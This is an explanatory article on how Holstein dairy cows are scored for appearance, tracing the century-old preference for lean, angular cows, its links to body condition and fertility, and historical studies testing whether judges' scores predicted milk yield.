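# Dairy cow appearance scoring that rewarded angular, thin Holsteins

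## How the appearance of a dairy cow is scored

Conformation, which breeders also call type, is the visible build of a cow. Judges at cattle shows and trained staff of breed associations assess it by comparing each animal with a written ideal for her breed. For more than a century, the ideal for the Holstein, the black-and-white breed that dominates milk production in North America and much of Europe, has favoured a sharp, lean, angular cow, because such cows tended to give a lot of milk. The look served as a proxy for milk yield because a person could judge it in a few minutes, while yield takes months to measure. From the 1980s onwards, genetic studies tied the same look to low body reserves, slower rebreeding and more disease. The link between the look and how long a cow stays in the herd is less settled.

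### The angular cow

Mississippi State University Extension (2024) tells people learning to judge that an angular cow has a long, lean neck and sharp withers (the ridge between the shoulder blades). She has no fat on her withers, back or rump, so her hip bones and pin bones (the two points of the pelvis on either side of the tail) stand out clearly. Her thighs are thin and curve inwards. The ribs matter most. Holstein Association USA's *Linear Descriptive Traits* (November 2024) describes the ideal rib bones as wide, flat and deep, with wide gaps between them and a slant toward the rear.

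This description combines traits of bone and fat. A cow's skeleton fixes the slant of her ribs for life, but her withers become less sharp and her thighs less lean as she puts on flesh. Her angularity score therefore depends partly on how fat she is that day.

An angular cow is the opposite of a beef animal, which is thick and rounded. In *Dairy Cattle Evaluation*, a University of Arkansas judging guide, Kutz explains that angular cows are preferred because a dairy cow should turn her feed into milk, and any feed she turns into fat is largely lost to milk production.

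A starved cow is harder to distinguish from a high-yielding one because both are thin. Lucy (2019), in *Stress, strain, and pregnancy outcome in postpartum cows*, points out that underfed and high-yielding cows go through many of the same hormonal changes and that both draw on their own tissue. The underfed cow does so to survive, while the high-yielding cow may do so even with all the feed she can eat, because her inherited physiology directs nutrients to the udder. The American ideal also includes a wide chest, strong bone and a degree of fatness that suits the stage of lactation, so its writers did not intend to reward emaciation. But a person cannot tell from bare hip bones alone whether a cow lost her fat through underfeeding or milk production.

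### Placings, final scores and linear traits

At a show, the judge ranks the cows in the ring by how close each comes to the ideal. Kutz notes that four cows can be placed in 24 possible orders. Students in judging contests must defend their order in a short speech that compares each cow with the next one down. Good judges weigh the same points differently. A placing only ranks a cow against the others in the ring that day, so breeders can't use it to compare her with a cow in another state.

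Judges evaluate cows against a 100-point score card from the Purebred Dairy Cattle Association, an umbrella body for the American breeds. The card allots 40 points to the udder, 25 to dairy strength, 20 to rear feet and legs, and 15 to frame, according to *Learning linear evaluation* by Halbach of the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2014). For many years the breed associations also used the card's main divisions to score cows on farms, until each developed a system to suit its breed, according to an article from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2020).

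That farm scoring is called classification. A classifier who works for the breed association visits the herd and scores the cows one by one. Holstein Association USA's *Classification* page describes a seven-month cycle of visits to each region and several programmes that differ in which cows the owner must present. The classifier marks each cow from 1 to 100 in five categories, based on how desirable she is compared with the "true-type" model, and allows for her age, number of calves and how long she has been in milk. The final score is the weighted sum of the five marks. The table shows the calculation for an invented cow, using the association's 2024 weights.

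| Category | Weight | Mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udder | 40% | 85 | 34 |
| Dairy strength | 20% | 90 | 18 |
| Feet and legs | 20% | 80 | 16 |
| Front end and capacity | 15% | 80 | 12 |
| Rump | 5% | 80 | 4 |
| **Final score** | | | **84** |

A score of 84 puts her at the top of the Good Plus grade (80 to 84). If the classifier had given her 95 for dairy strength, she would have scored 85 and been graded Very Good, which can matter when her owner sells her or her calves. Dairy strength covers most of the angular features (ribs, thighs, withers, neck and skin), as well as width of chest and spring of the fore ribs.

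In linear scoring, by contrast, the classifier takes one feature at a time and records where the cow falls between two biological extremes, on a scale from 1 to 50. According to Halbach, the score describes the degree of a trait rather than its desirability. For stature, 1 to 5 means extremely short and 45 to 50 extremely tall. Some scales have physical anchors, such as rump width, where two inches at the pins scores 1 and seven inches scores 50. A highlighted border on the sheet marks the optimum for each trait as a guide to reading the score, but the classifier's task is only to place the cow on the scale. The ends of the scale are set to fit the population, so Holstein Association USA revised its stature scale in December 2024 after a measuring project found that its cows were taller and more varied in height than the old scale allowed for.

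Dairy form, the most relevant linear trait here, is scored from "extremely tight" to "extremely open". It nominally measures the spacing of the ribs, but Dechow (2003), in *Body Condition Score and Dairy Form as Indicators of Dairy Cattle Disease*, thought it likely that many American classifiers considered the cow's whole angular outline when they scored it. Other countries score a similar trait, long called angularity and now called rib structure. The World Holstein Friesian Federation, which tries to standardise scoring across national associations, defines rib structure by the arch and angle of the ribs, weighted 60 to 40, and explicitly excludes openness. According to de Jong (2026), in *Progress of type harmonisation*, the United States, Canada and two other countries told a workshop in April 2026 that they did not apply this definition. The federation concedes that rib structure is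 "not a true linear trait", since no single measurement captures it.

### Body condition and the weeks after calving

Farmers and vets rate fatness separately with a body condition score, judging by eye or by hand how much fat a cow carries under her skin. Potts (2022), in *Dairy cattle feeding*, calls the score an indirect measure of her energy balance. American farms usually use a scale from 1 (thin) to 5 (fat), and the international Holstein scale runs from 1 to 9. Holstein Association USA, whose classifiers began recording condition in 1997, uses 1 to 50 and still lists condition as a research trait.

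Classifiers had to learn how to use the new score. When Dechow analysed the first records, he dropped the data of 11 of the 29 classifiers. Ten had given the same score to more than 30 percent of the young cows they saw, and the eleventh's scores agreed poorly with the other classifiers'.

Under the international definition, the classifier looks at the fat over the tail head and rump, and for most cows over the loin as well. The dairy judge hopes to see no fat in these places, among others, and treats it as a fault, while the classifier treats it as a reserve that the cow needs after she calves.

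A cow's milk yield climbs quickly in the first weeks after calving. The extension review *Impact of Genetic Selection on Female Fertility* reports that on large commercial farms it peaks at 40 to 45 kg a day for cows with their first calf and 50 to 55 kg for older cows. She cannot eat enough to supply the energy this takes. This shortfall is called negative energy balance. She makes it up from her own fat, then rebuilds her stores late in the lactation and in the dry weeks before the next calf. Some loss of condition is normal in any good cow, but it becomes a problem if she starts with little fat or loses a great deal.

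According to Lucy, growth hormone rises after calving and prompts the liver to make glucose and fat tissue to release fatty acids. It also blunts the action of insulin, so muscle and fat take up less glucose, leaving more for milk. Blood glucose and insulin still stay low. With little insulin, the liver responds weakly to growth hormone and produces less IGF-1, a hormone that helps the ovary's follicles mature. If glucose falls too low, the cow burns fatty acids incompletely and may develop ketosis, a common disease of early lactation.

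The shortage also affects the brain. Kang, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe the likely mechanism in *Nutritional Regulation of Reproductive Physiology in Ruminants*. Depleted fat tissue releases less leptin, which makes a group of nerve cells that produce kisspeptin less active. These cells drive the pulses of GnRH, the brain hormone that makes the pituitary gland release luteinising hormone (LH), so the LH pulses slow down. Part of the evidence comes from rodents, though researchers did restore some of the LH in underfed ewes by giving leptin directly into their brains.

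A follicle needs frequent LH pulses to finish growing. *Influences of nutrition and metabolism on reproduction of the female ruminant* describes how it makes less oestradiol without them and when IGF-1 and insulin are low. If there is too little oestradiol, the cow doesn't have the LH surge that releases the egg, and she doesn't come into heat, the few hours when she would stand to be mounted and the farmer would know to inseminate her.

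A late first ovulation after calving also delays the first visible heat and the first insemination, because cows usually show no sign of heat when they first ovulate. *Relationship between the timing of the first postpartum ovulation and antral follicle counts in Holstein cows* reports that only about 10 percent of cows show standing heat at the first ovulation, compared with about 40 percent at the second. Breeders measure the resulting delay in days open, the number of days from calving to the next conception.

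Thin cows were much less likely to be ovulating in figures from Lopez and colleagues (2005), reproduced in *Impact of Genetic Selection on Female Fertility*. Among lactating American Holsteins, 83 percent of those with a condition score of 2.5 or less on the five-point scale were not ovulating, compared with 34 percent at 3.0 and 9 percent at 3.5 or more. Daily milk yield made almost no difference. Of the cows giving 25 to 30 kg, 28 percent were not ovulating, compared with 26 percent of those giving 50 to 55 kg. That counts against the simple view that milk itself makes cows infertile. Cows can also be too fat. Kang and colleagues give 3.0 to 3.5 as the best range at calving, and fat cows have more difficult calvings, more infections and more metabolic disease, according to Penn State Extension's *Body condition scoring as a tool for dairy herd management*.

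### Heritability and correlated response

Feeding and housing explain much of the difference between one cow and another. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences. The higher it is, the faster breeding can change the trait. A genetic correlation measures how closely the inherited influences on two traits vary together, on a scale from −1 to +1.

As an invented example, suppose that scores for rear udder height have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 6 points and a heritability of 0.25. The variance is 6 squared, or 36. A quarter of that, 9, is inherited, so the genetic standard deviation is the square root of 9, or 3 points. If a breeder picks parents that average 12 points above the rest, the daughters should average 12 × 0.25 = 3 points above, which is one genetic standard deviation.

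If stature has a genetic standard deviation of 4 points and a genetic correlation of 0.5 with udder height, the expected change in stature is the correlation, times the change in udder height in genetic standard deviations, times the genetic standard deviation of stature, or 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 points. The daughters are taller even though the breeder never considered height, which geneticists call a correlated response. These numbers are hypothetical, but the link between the traits is real. Graham and Bewley, in *About the Holstein Conformation Composite (HCC)*, warn that heavy selection for high, wide rear udders makes Holsteins taller. Angularity has also changed as a correlated response. Dechow cites an experimental herd in which a line bred for yield became more angular and thinner than a control line kept at the genetic level of 1964.

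Appearance is more heritable than fertility or health, so it changes faster when breeders select equally hard on each. Dechow estimated the heritability of body condition, as classifiers score it, at 0.22. The heritability of the American measure of fertility was 0.04, and no disease trait in Denmark's national evaluations had a heritability above 0.05.

Geneticists also use the correlation to test whether two countries are scoring the same thing. According to de Jong, the average correlation between countries in December 2025 was 0.91 for stature but only 0.71 for rib structure. An estimate of angularity's effects in one country may therefore not fully apply in another.

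A genetic correlation does not show that one trait causes the other. The same genes may affect both traits separately, or a third trait, such as milk yield, may influence both. Fertility can also affect milk yield, rather than the other way round. *Impact of Genetic Selection on Female Fertility* notes that a cow who fails to conceive tends to give more milk over the lactation, because no calf is competing for her nutrients. If classifiers let thinness influence their marks for dairy form, the scoring itself creates some of the correlation between dairy form and body condition. Breeders can still use the correlation to predict the effects of selection, whatever its cause, but a farmer would need other evidence to know whether feeding up an angular cow will get her in calf.

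### From daughters' scores to the next generation

Breeders judge a bull largely by his daughters, because he has no udder and gives no milk. Geneticists compare each daughter with other cows in the same herd at the same time, which removes most of the effect of management. Because a bull's daughters are spread over many herds, mistakes in a few herds have little effect on his result. Holstein Association USA counts only the scores of cows that its programme required the owner to present, to stop owners from showing just their favourites.

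These safeguards deal with local error but not with a preference that every classifier shares, because a written ideal that favours lean cows applies to all herds.

A bull's Predicted Transmitting Ability for Type (PTAT) is the amount by which his daughters are expected to differ from the breed average in overall appearance. Graham and Bewley state that PTAT is based only on final score. Their April 2026 figures cover 4,375 available bulls, including some born in 2025 that are too young to have daughters producing milk. Geneticists predict PTAT for these young bulls from DNA, using the scores that classifiers gave to the bulls' relatives and predecessors.

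Through artificial insemination, one popular bull can sire thousands of daughters across many herds, and his sons' semen may later be sold as well. A farmer who orders semen by PTAT is selecting for every trait that affects the final score, including dairy strength, which makes up a fifth of it.

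## What American score cards and show judges asked for

Holstein classifiers now score dairy strength against a description that is older than classification. Most of its phrases were already on the score cards that American agricultural colleges gave their students around 1900. Later committees changed the cards' point values far more than their wording.

### The wedge-shaped cow

Breeders in the Channel Islands drew up scales of points for dairy cattle in the 1830s, and American Guernsey breeders followed in 1887, according to *Weighting Components of Type in Classifying Holsteins* (Atkeson, 1967). By the turn of the century, agricultural colleges had their own score cards, which Rommel (1904) collected for the United States Department of Agriculture in *The Score Card in Stock Judging at Agricultural Colleges*.

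The dairy cards in that collection are similar. They describe a body that is wedge-shaped from the front, side and top, with lean, thin withers, widely spaced ribs and thin thighs. On Iowa's card, a cow in milk was supposed to look "lean, though vigorous". Kansas instructors took leanness as a sign of a nervous temperament, which was considered a good quality. Maryland instructors gave "nervous energy" 23 of 100 points, as many as digestion. Barrows and Davis (1916), in *Judging the Dairy Cow as a Subject of Instruction in Secondary Schools*, still thought nervous energy essential to a productive cow.

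Rommel expected the cards to be used only in the classroom. Show judges had practically given them up, except for poultry, and no judge facing thirty or forty animals would use one. A competent judge who scored two animals by points could rank them in the opposite order from the one he would have chosen by comparing them side by side. Students learned from the card where to look and how much each part mattered, and then stopped using it.

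Barrows and Davis describe the three wedges in the department's Bulletin 434, a manual for high-school teachers, and say that wider angles are better in all three. From about 30 feet to the side, the lines of the back and belly should spread apart from the nose to the flank. From above, two straight lines should run from the point of the withers to wide-set hip bones. From the front, the shoulders should slope outwards from sharp withers to the tops of the forelegs.

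The bulletin's card gave 6 points for the wedge shape, 2 for the withers, 2 for a moderately thin neck and 1 for muscular flesh. The chest was worth 8 and the barrel (the trunk behind the chest, which holds the stomach) 10, so even this early card gave more points for room in the body (18) than for leanness (11). The udder, with its teats and veins, was worth 35. To score a part, the student multiplied its points by a grade from 1.0 for perfect down to 0.5 for poor. A defective chest, graded 0.7, earned 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 points.

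Fat counted against a cow because feed that turns into flesh does not turn into milk, a reason Kutz still gives a century later. Barrows and Davis thought excess flesh on a cow in milk showed a lack of specialisation. They objected to thick thighs for the same reason, and also because such thighs left no room for a broad udder.

Barrows and Davis wrote that a sensible buyer would want to know how much milk a cow gave, what she ate and whether she was healthy, and would want to milk her himself. But many farmers kept no records, and some cows were dry on the day of the sale. In those cases the buyer could fall back on the cow's form, which they said had a marked correlation with the power to produce. They also advised teachers to check students' scores against milk records wherever a farmer had them.

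Barrows and Davis also claimed that production and reproduction are so closely related that "the form which indicates heavy production will usually denote ..." To stockmen, a good breeder can be a cow that conceives and calves regularly or one that passes her quality on to her calves. The first meaning seems more likely here because the sentence begins with reproduction. On that reading, a farmer who chose a lean, wedge-shaped cow for her milk would usually get fertility as well. The claim may have been true of cows in 1916, but Barrows and Davis cited no calving records for it, and genetic studies from later decades suggest the opposite.

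By 1936 the American Dairy Science Association, the researchers' professional society, had approved a score card for all breeds. Petersen and Searles (1936) printed it in *Judging Dairy Cattle*, for Minnesota farmers and students. The card gives the lean look its own heading, "dairy conformation", worth 15 points, and they called the absence of excess flesh its first essential. Another 15 points go to constitution, vigour and condition. Five of these are for a cow that is thrifty, vigorous and "in good flesh but not beefy", so a student using the card could take points off a cow for being too thin.

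In a note under the card, Petersen and Searles warned against giving a thin beef animal a good score as a dairy cow. They explained that an underfed beef cow takes on the triple wedge of the dairy type, and only her poorly developed udder distinguishes her from a dairy cow. Students could make the opposite mistake with dry cows and with heifers about to calve, which put on flesh and become broad over the withers but lose the flesh quickly after calving. They also wrote that a cow with excellent dairy conformation, a large capacity for feed and a fine udder might still not produce heavily for long if she lacked vigour.

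### One card for every breed

The five main dairy breed associations founded the Purebred Dairy Cattle Association in 1940. One of their chief aims was a common score card, which came out in 1943. The copyright line on the current card lists revisions in 1957, 1971, 1994, 2009 and 2025. A reprint of the 2009 card in Mississippi State University Extension's *Dairy Cattle Judging* also lists one in 1982, which must be right, since the association called the 2009 card its sixth edition. At least one state required graders to use the card for a time. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Ag 93*, a farm regulation, required state graders to judge animals by the 1957 edition.

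The Holstein association set its own weights for classification. Its January 1967 card allots 20 points to dairy character (the older heading for leanness, sharpness and openness of rib), 20 to body capacity, and 30 each to general appearance and the udder.

Atkeson checked whether classifiers kept to these weights, using data from 12,890 Holsteins in 96 Michigan herds that nine classifiers had scored between 1963 and 1966. Atkeson ran a regression on a subset of 2,210 scores to measure how strongly each part's mark affected the final score. Dairy character had about 13 percent of the total influence instead of the official 20, and general appearance had 37 percent instead of 30. Atkeson concluded that classifiers were giving dairy character too little weight. But part of the gap may come from the method. Marks for dairy character varied less than the others, and a mark that is nearly the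 same for every cow can't change the final score much, whatever its official weight.

Kutz's manual includes the unified card in use just before 2009. Dairy character again has 20 points, the udder has 40, frame has 15, and feet and legs have 15. Body capacity has only 10, and the drop from 20 may reflect a difference between the Holstein association and the joint body rather than a change over time. The card defines dairy character as "physical evidence of milking ability", judged mainly by openness and angularity "while maintaining strength". The parts to consider, in order of priority, are the ribs, thighs, withers, neck and skin.

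In 2009 the association merged dairy character and body capacity into one heading, dairy strength, worth 25 points. *New Dairy Cow Unified Scorecard*, the announcement published in Dairy Herd Management, lists the aims as a longer productive life, sound anatomy, and a better fit with modern housing and animal welfare. The revisers wanted to balance a cow's "dairy and strength characteristics", to put movement first when judging feet and legs, and to give less credit for height. Cows of all dairy breeds had grown much taller over the previous 15 years, and many no longer fitted their stalls.

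The 2009 card was also the first to assign points to each part of the body, so readers can see how the merger affected the scoring of leanness.

| Part | Points | What the card wants | Heading before 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribs | 8 | Wide apart; flat, deep bones that slant to the rear | Dairy character |
| Chest | 6 | Deep, with a wide floor | Body capacity |
| Barrel | 4 | Long, deep and wide | Body capacity |
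| Thighs | 2 | Lean and incurving | Dairy character |
| Neck | 2 | Long and lean | Dairy character |
| Withers | 2 | Sharp | Dairy character |
| Skin | 1 | Thin and loose | Dairy character |

The two old headings had 30 points between them, and the new one has 25. The chest and barrel kept their 10 points, while the parts that used to make up dairy character dropped from 20 to 15. More than half of those 15 are for the ribs. The thighs, neck and withers, where leanness shows most directly, count for 6 of the 100 points on the card.

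The heading's definition also changed to cover more than the signs of milk production. Dairy strength is a combination of "dairyness and strength" that supports sustained production and longevity. Under the new card, body condition should suit the stage of lactation, which judges using the older card only had to consider.

### The 2025 card and the missing fault

When the association revised the card again in 2025, it barely changed the passage on dairy strength. The withers should still be sharp, with the backbone prominent behind them, and the thighs lean. The association also kept the sentence on condition, which says a judge should accept a cow that is thin two months after calving and expect her to have regained flesh by the end of the lactation. But the card gives no range of body condition scores for either stage, so the judge has to decide what is appropriate.

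The reverse of the card lists faults and their penalties, which range from slight discrimination to disqualification. "Overconditioned" carries slight to serious discrimination, the same range as weak pasterns or inadequate size. The list has no entry for a cow that is too thin, and had none in 2009.

A judge can still mark a thin cow down under the sentence on condition or the general demand for strength. The Brown Swiss description calls frailness undesirable, and the Holstein should have "rugged, feminine qualities" along with size and vigour. But fat is a listed fault, while a judge who objects to thinness has to rely on a general phrase. The 1936 card was more balanced, with five points for good flesh.

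The minimum weight for most breeds changed in 2025. A mature Holstein in milk should now weigh at least 1,600 pounds, up from 1,400 in 2009. The 1936 card listed 1,350 pounds, and Bulletin 434 listed 1,200. The heavier standard does little to protect a cow's fat reserves, because a tall animal with a deep barrel can reach the weight while carrying little fat.

Holstein Association USA classifies by its own text, and the 2024 version stays close to the unified card. It repeats the sentence on condition nearly word for word and describes the withers and thighs in the same terms. Dairy strength makes up 25 percent of the final score for bulls, a larger share than for cows. The barrel has moved to another category, front end and capacity. Within dairy strength, width of chest and spring of the fore ribs rank right after the ribs and ahead of the thighs, withers and neck, but the association does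 not publish points for the separate parts.

The association's linear scoring includes a trait called strength, which runs from "extremely narrow and frail" to extremely strong and wide. Strength describes the width and substance of the body, and fatness is a separate trait.

### Placing a class and giving reasons

Young people learn the ideal by judging classes of four animals, and the two extension manuals describe much the same routine. The student first stands at least 25 feet away and looks at all four from the front, side and rear. Mississippi State University Extension tells beginners to place the animal nearest the ideal first and the one furthest from it last, so that only the middle pair is left to rank. Kutz prefers to look for a clear top, a clear bottom or two natural pairs. The student then moves closer to take notes and hands in a card with the order. Students have about ten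 minutes in all.

The student has two minutes to defend the placing, without notes, standing five or six feet from an official. For each pair of cows, the student begins with the most important difference and then "grants" the lower-placed cow her good points. The placing and the reasons each count for half the marks.

The reasons have to be comparative and positive. Kutz tells students never to call a cow "less beefy", although the model speech that Petersen and Searles printed in 1936 used those words. A student who places a cow higher for being thinner should call her leaner, cleaner or sharper. Kutz's stock phrases for dairy character include "more milky appearance" and "carrying less flesh". The Mississippi list includes "sharper at the point of withers", "more prominent about the hips and pins" and thighs that are "leaner or thinner".

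These comparisons have no upper limit. For the legs and rump, the manuals include phrases that imply a right amount, such as a "more correct set to the hock" or a "more nearly correct rump angle", because a leg can be too straight as well as too bent. They have no similar phrase for dairy character, such as one meaning that a cow's withers are sharp enough. The nine criticisms under dairy character in the Mississippi list are for being thick, fleshy, tight-ribbed, coarse or plain, and none is for being thin. The closest criticism, "narrow, weak, and frail", is listed under body capacity.

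Judging guides differ on how to treat recently calved, or "fresh", cows. Alberta Agriculture's *4-H Judging Manual*, written for a Canadian youth programme, explains that a cow two months into her lactation shows more dairy character than a similar cow nine months in, who carries more body fat, and says students should allow for this. Yet the Mississippi list of useful phrases includes "placing the more recently fresh cow over" and "she has an advantage in stage of lactation". The advantage is mainly in the udder, which is fullest in the weeks when a cow also draws most heavily on her fat.

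The Alberta manual warns that "too dairy" cows may be frail, and that there is a point at which a cow lacks the strength to produce. The warning includes no way for students to recognise that point. The manual also calls for hip bones that are wide "but not prominent", whereas the Mississippi manual calls for sharply defined ones.

Kutz reprints the official reasons that Lynn Harbaugh, a judge from Wisconsin, gave for placing a Holstein class in the 2007 contest of the magazine *Hoard's Dairyman*. The winner had the best udder and excelled in "power and angularity", with a deep, wide chest. Harbaugh admired another cow's deep, wide frame and correct feet and legs but placed her last because she lacked angularity and a balanced udder. In a model speech for Brown Swiss in the Mississippi manual, the student places the more refined and angular cow over one with "a tremendous advantage in size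 and scale". That winner also had the better udder, so neither case isolates the effect of leanness, but in both a larger or stronger frame was not enough to win.

The way judging contests are marked helps to pass the ideal on. On the usual scale, printed by Petersen and Searles, four cows make six pairs, and a student loses 15 points for each pair in the wrong order. A student who swaps two neighbours gets 85, and one who reverses the whole class gets 10. (If the official thinks a pair close, the penalty can be as low as 5.) The right answer is the official's own order, and Kutz says the aim is to come closer to the officials' decisions than the other contestants do. Barrows and Davis had wanted teachers to check students' judgement against milk records, but a contest marked in this way has no such check. If the officials favour sharp withers, the students who learn that preference fastest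 win, and some of them later become officials.

Students judge heifers in the same way, though a heifer has never given milk. The heifer card in the Mississippi manual, which Ted Halbach and the University of Wisconsin–Madison judging team drew up, gives 25 points of 100 to dairy character as evidence of "potential milking ability". It has more caveats about flesh than the card for cows. Its standard is angularity "without weakness", and it allows older yearlings to carry more condition as they approach calving.

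### Show winners and the choice of bulls

There is little evidence on how thin the winning cows were. Atkeson, citing 1956 work by McGilliard and Lush, notes that show cattle are a highly selected group and that condition and fitting (washing, clipping and otherwise preparing an animal for show) get more attention in the ring than in classification. This indicates that condition mattered, but not whether judges preferred fatter or thinner cows. The Purebred Dairy Cattle Association's *PDCA Fitting & Showing Scorecard* (2014) gives 5 points of 100 for an animal's "condition and thriftiness", but judges use that card to rate the exhibitor's work. Settling the question would require comparing champions' body condition scores with those of other cows at the same stage of lactation.

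In Holstein Association USA's *The Pulse* (2022), Corey Geiger, then the association's president, describes the conferences it began holding for show judges in 2010. Judges discussed ethics, stature and other topics, and afterwards, Geiger writes, "the tallest didn't always win." The remark implies that height had often decided a class before, and that judges can change their habits when the breed association brings them together. Geiger does not mention thinness. The national list had only 47 judges in 2021, and exhibitors could enter eleven national shows in 2022.

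It is just as hard to say how far shows influenced which bulls farmers used. Breeders had a commercial reason to follow show results. Petersen and Searles wrote that, other things being equal, the cow with the best style and appearance would command the highest price, and Geiger reports a flurry of sales of likely class winners at major national shows. Some families also won repeatedly. The Jersey bull Fern's Wexford Noble was grand champion at the National Dairy Show in three years, and both his sire and his son won the same title. But such wins don't show how many farmers who never exhibited a cow chose a bull because of show results. It is easier to trace how classification influenced the choice of bulls through PTAT.

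### The case for dairy character

Defenders of the ideal can answer that openness of rib depends on the skeleton, not on thinness. In the Mississippi manual, wide ribs are a sign that a cow can carry a calf well. On the unified card, the ribs are worth more points than the thighs, neck and withers combined.

They can also point out that judges have always had to reward strength. Bulletin 434 praised a large chest as the sign of a strong constitution, and the present card gives the chest and barrel 10 of the 25 points for dairy strength. According to the Alberta manual, "a cow with good dairy character will also be strong." On this view, a frail, narrow cow was never the ideal, and a judge who placed her first was misreading the card. The Mississippi manual says that certain features are genetically linked to longer herd life and higher lifetime production. Its examples include udder support,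 feet and legs, and body size, but not dairy character.

The argument about the ribs is sound but limited. The argument about strength is weaker, because strength in these texts mostly means width of chest and substance of bone, and a cow can have both with very little fat. Giving points for a wide chest therefore penalises narrow cows but not wide cows without reserves. In the passage on dairy strength, only the sentence on body condition deals with reserves, and it has no points of its own.

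Even the ribs are hard to judge separately from flesh, because fat hides the gaps between them. Petersen and Searles told students to feel the ribs to check whether a covering of flesh had misled them. They also told students to make their first placing from at least twenty feet away and use the closer examination to confirm it.

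## Whether judges' scores predicted milk

Anyone with a score card and milk records could test the belief that a lean, wedge-shaped cow gives more milk, but for a long time hardly anyone did. In *Form and Performance of the Dairy Cow*, a student thesis at Michigan Agricultural College, Shoesmith and Kaylor (1901) complained that this much-discussed subject had received almost no scientific study. They scored three herds and compared the scores with a year's production in two of them.

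The results were mixed. In the college's herd of 27 cows, the half with the higher scores made slightly more butter per cow (339 pounds against 329) but gave about 400 pounds less milk. In a private herd of 25, the half that made more butter (458 pounds per cow against 341) had the same average score as the other half, 82.2. When the two students split that herd by milk instead, the better half scored five points higher. They concluded that the best-built cows tended to produce the most, though not always. They thought a proper test would need 75 to 100 cows of one breed.

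### Gowen's Jerseys

John Gowen, a biologist at the Maine Agricultural Experiment Station, studied many more cows. *Report of Progress on Animal Husbandry Investigations in 1919* (Gowen, 1919) summarised his study of 1,674 Jerseys, which was published in full the next year. About 140 well-known dairymen had scored the cows on the breed's 18-item card from 1903. All the cows were in the Registry of Merit, the Jersey club's list of cows that had passed a production test, so Gowen could compare each cow's marks with her milk yield.

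| What Gowen compared with a year's milk | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Total score | 0.19 |
| Milk veins (the large veins under the belly) | 0.19 |
| Udder large and not fleshy | 0.19 |
| Rear udder well rounded | 0.17 |
| Wedge shape, with a deep, large paunch | 0.17 |
| General appearance | 0.11 |
| Thighs flat and well cut out | 0.09 |
| Neck thin, and thin at the withers | 0.05 |
| Depth and breadth of chest | 0.02 |
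| Straight back | −0.07 |
| Seven days' milk from the same lactation (Holsteins) | 0.57 |
| Seven days' milk from another lactation (Holsteins) | 0.55 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other. The total score accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in yield, while a single week's milk accounted for about a third. The marks that show leanness most directly, for the thighs and for the neck and withers, accounted for less than 1 percent each. The mark for wedge shape accounted for more, but the scorecard combined wedge shape with a large paunch, so the mark may reflect how much feed a cow could hold as much as how lean she was.

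Gowen's sample probably made the judges look worse than they were. Cows had to produce a set amount of butterfat to enter the registry, so the sample left out the poorest milkers, which should have been the easiest to spot. But the results for the seven-day test, with which the judges were compared, have the same weakness, because those Holsteins also came from a registry with an entry requirement.

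### Good judges and poor ones

An average over 140 people could hide a few skilled judges, so Gowen (1921), in *Report of Progress on Animal Husbandry Investigations in 1920*, looked separately at 19 judges who had each scored at least 25 cows with known yields. The correlation between a judge's total scores and the cows' milk yields ranged from −0.10 to 0.61 and averaged 0.25. Gowen counted nine judges who could clearly pick the better milkers, eight who were mediocre and two who tended to give the poorer milkers higher scores.

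Gowen took the higher average as a sign that these 19 were better judges than the typical dairyman. Part of the increase may have come from analyzing each judge's scores separately. Two judges could both rank their cows correctly even if one scored every cow several points lower, and pooling their scores would weaken the correlation.

Gowen (1923), in *Studies on Conformation in Relation to Milk Producing Capacity in Cattle*, then found that one of the main differences between the good judges and the others was how they marked the wedge shape. The six best judges' marks for it had an average correlation of 0.42 with milk, compared with 0.18 for the middle six and zero for the bottom seven. Judging milk veins took less skill, with averages of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 for the same three groups.

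Gowen believed that judging was a general ability because judges who did well on one part of the cow tended to do well on others. One judge came in the top group on all eight points Gowen used for ranking, and two came in the bottom group on six. But each judge's results all came from one set of cows, so a lucky set could have raised several correlations at once. Chance could also explain much of the spread between judges. With only 25 cows, a judge whose true correlation was 0.25 would often get a result anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, nearly the whole range Gowen found. Results would have varied less for judges who had scored more cows. Gowen would have had to test the same judges on a second set of cows to separate skill from luck.

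Even the best judges' scores predicted milk less well than a seven-day milk record. When Gowen averaged the top groups from all eight rankings, the correlation between total score and milk was 0.38, and Gowen estimated that a seven-day record was about twice as valuable. Anyone could weigh milk accurately, while a score depended on the judge. Gowen advised buyers who had no records and doubted their own eye to rely on the milk veins, rear udder, udder size and total score, a list that omits the wedge shape and thin thighs.

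The findings reached New Zealand, where a newspaper article, *Judging Dairy Cows*, said that milk testing had led most men to stop trusting the size of the udder or the straightness of the rump, but that the old belief in these features was slow to disappear.

### What Holstein classifiers' marks could predict

Atkeson's thesis on Michigan Holsteins, which showed that classifiers gave dairy character less weight than the card did, also compared the marks with milk production. Atkeson first checked how closely the four main marks predicted the final score. The correlation was 0.95, and adding the separate marks for fore udder, rear udder, feet and legs, and rump made no difference. The final score was therefore close to a fixed formula, though not the one printed on the card. Atkeson also calculated the weights for 3,991 Holsteins in an earlier study by Mitchell and colleagues, where dairy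 character had only 8 percent of the influence on the final score.

The second step used 1,456 cows that classifiers had scored for the first time, each with a milk record that began in the twelve months before the visit. Atkeson calculated which weights would have predicted milk best.

| Part of the cow | Weight on the card | Weight classifiers used | Best weight for predicting milk | Correlation with milk |
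|---|---|---|---|---|
| General appearance | 30% | 37% | 15% (negative) | 0.06 |
| Dairy character | 20% | 13% | 69% | 0.36 |
| Body capacity | 20% | 17% | 6% | 0.09 |
| Udder | 30% | 33% | 10% (negative) | 0.03 |

Dairy character alone predicted milk almost as well as all the marks together, with a correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.37. Among cows with equal marks for the other parts, one grade more of dairy character (Good Plus rather than Good, for example) went with about 2,000 pounds more milk, when the average cow gave about 15,000. A higher mark for general appearance or the udder went with slightly less milk.

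The final score predicted milk much less well than dairy character did. Its estimated correlation with milk was about 0.10, calculated by multiplying each part's effect on the score by that part's correlation with milk and adding the results (0.42 × 0.06 + 0.14 × 0.36 + 0.19 × 0.09 + 0.38 × 0.03). A farmer who bought cows on their final score in the 1960s got a little extra milk at best, and about half of that came from dairy character.

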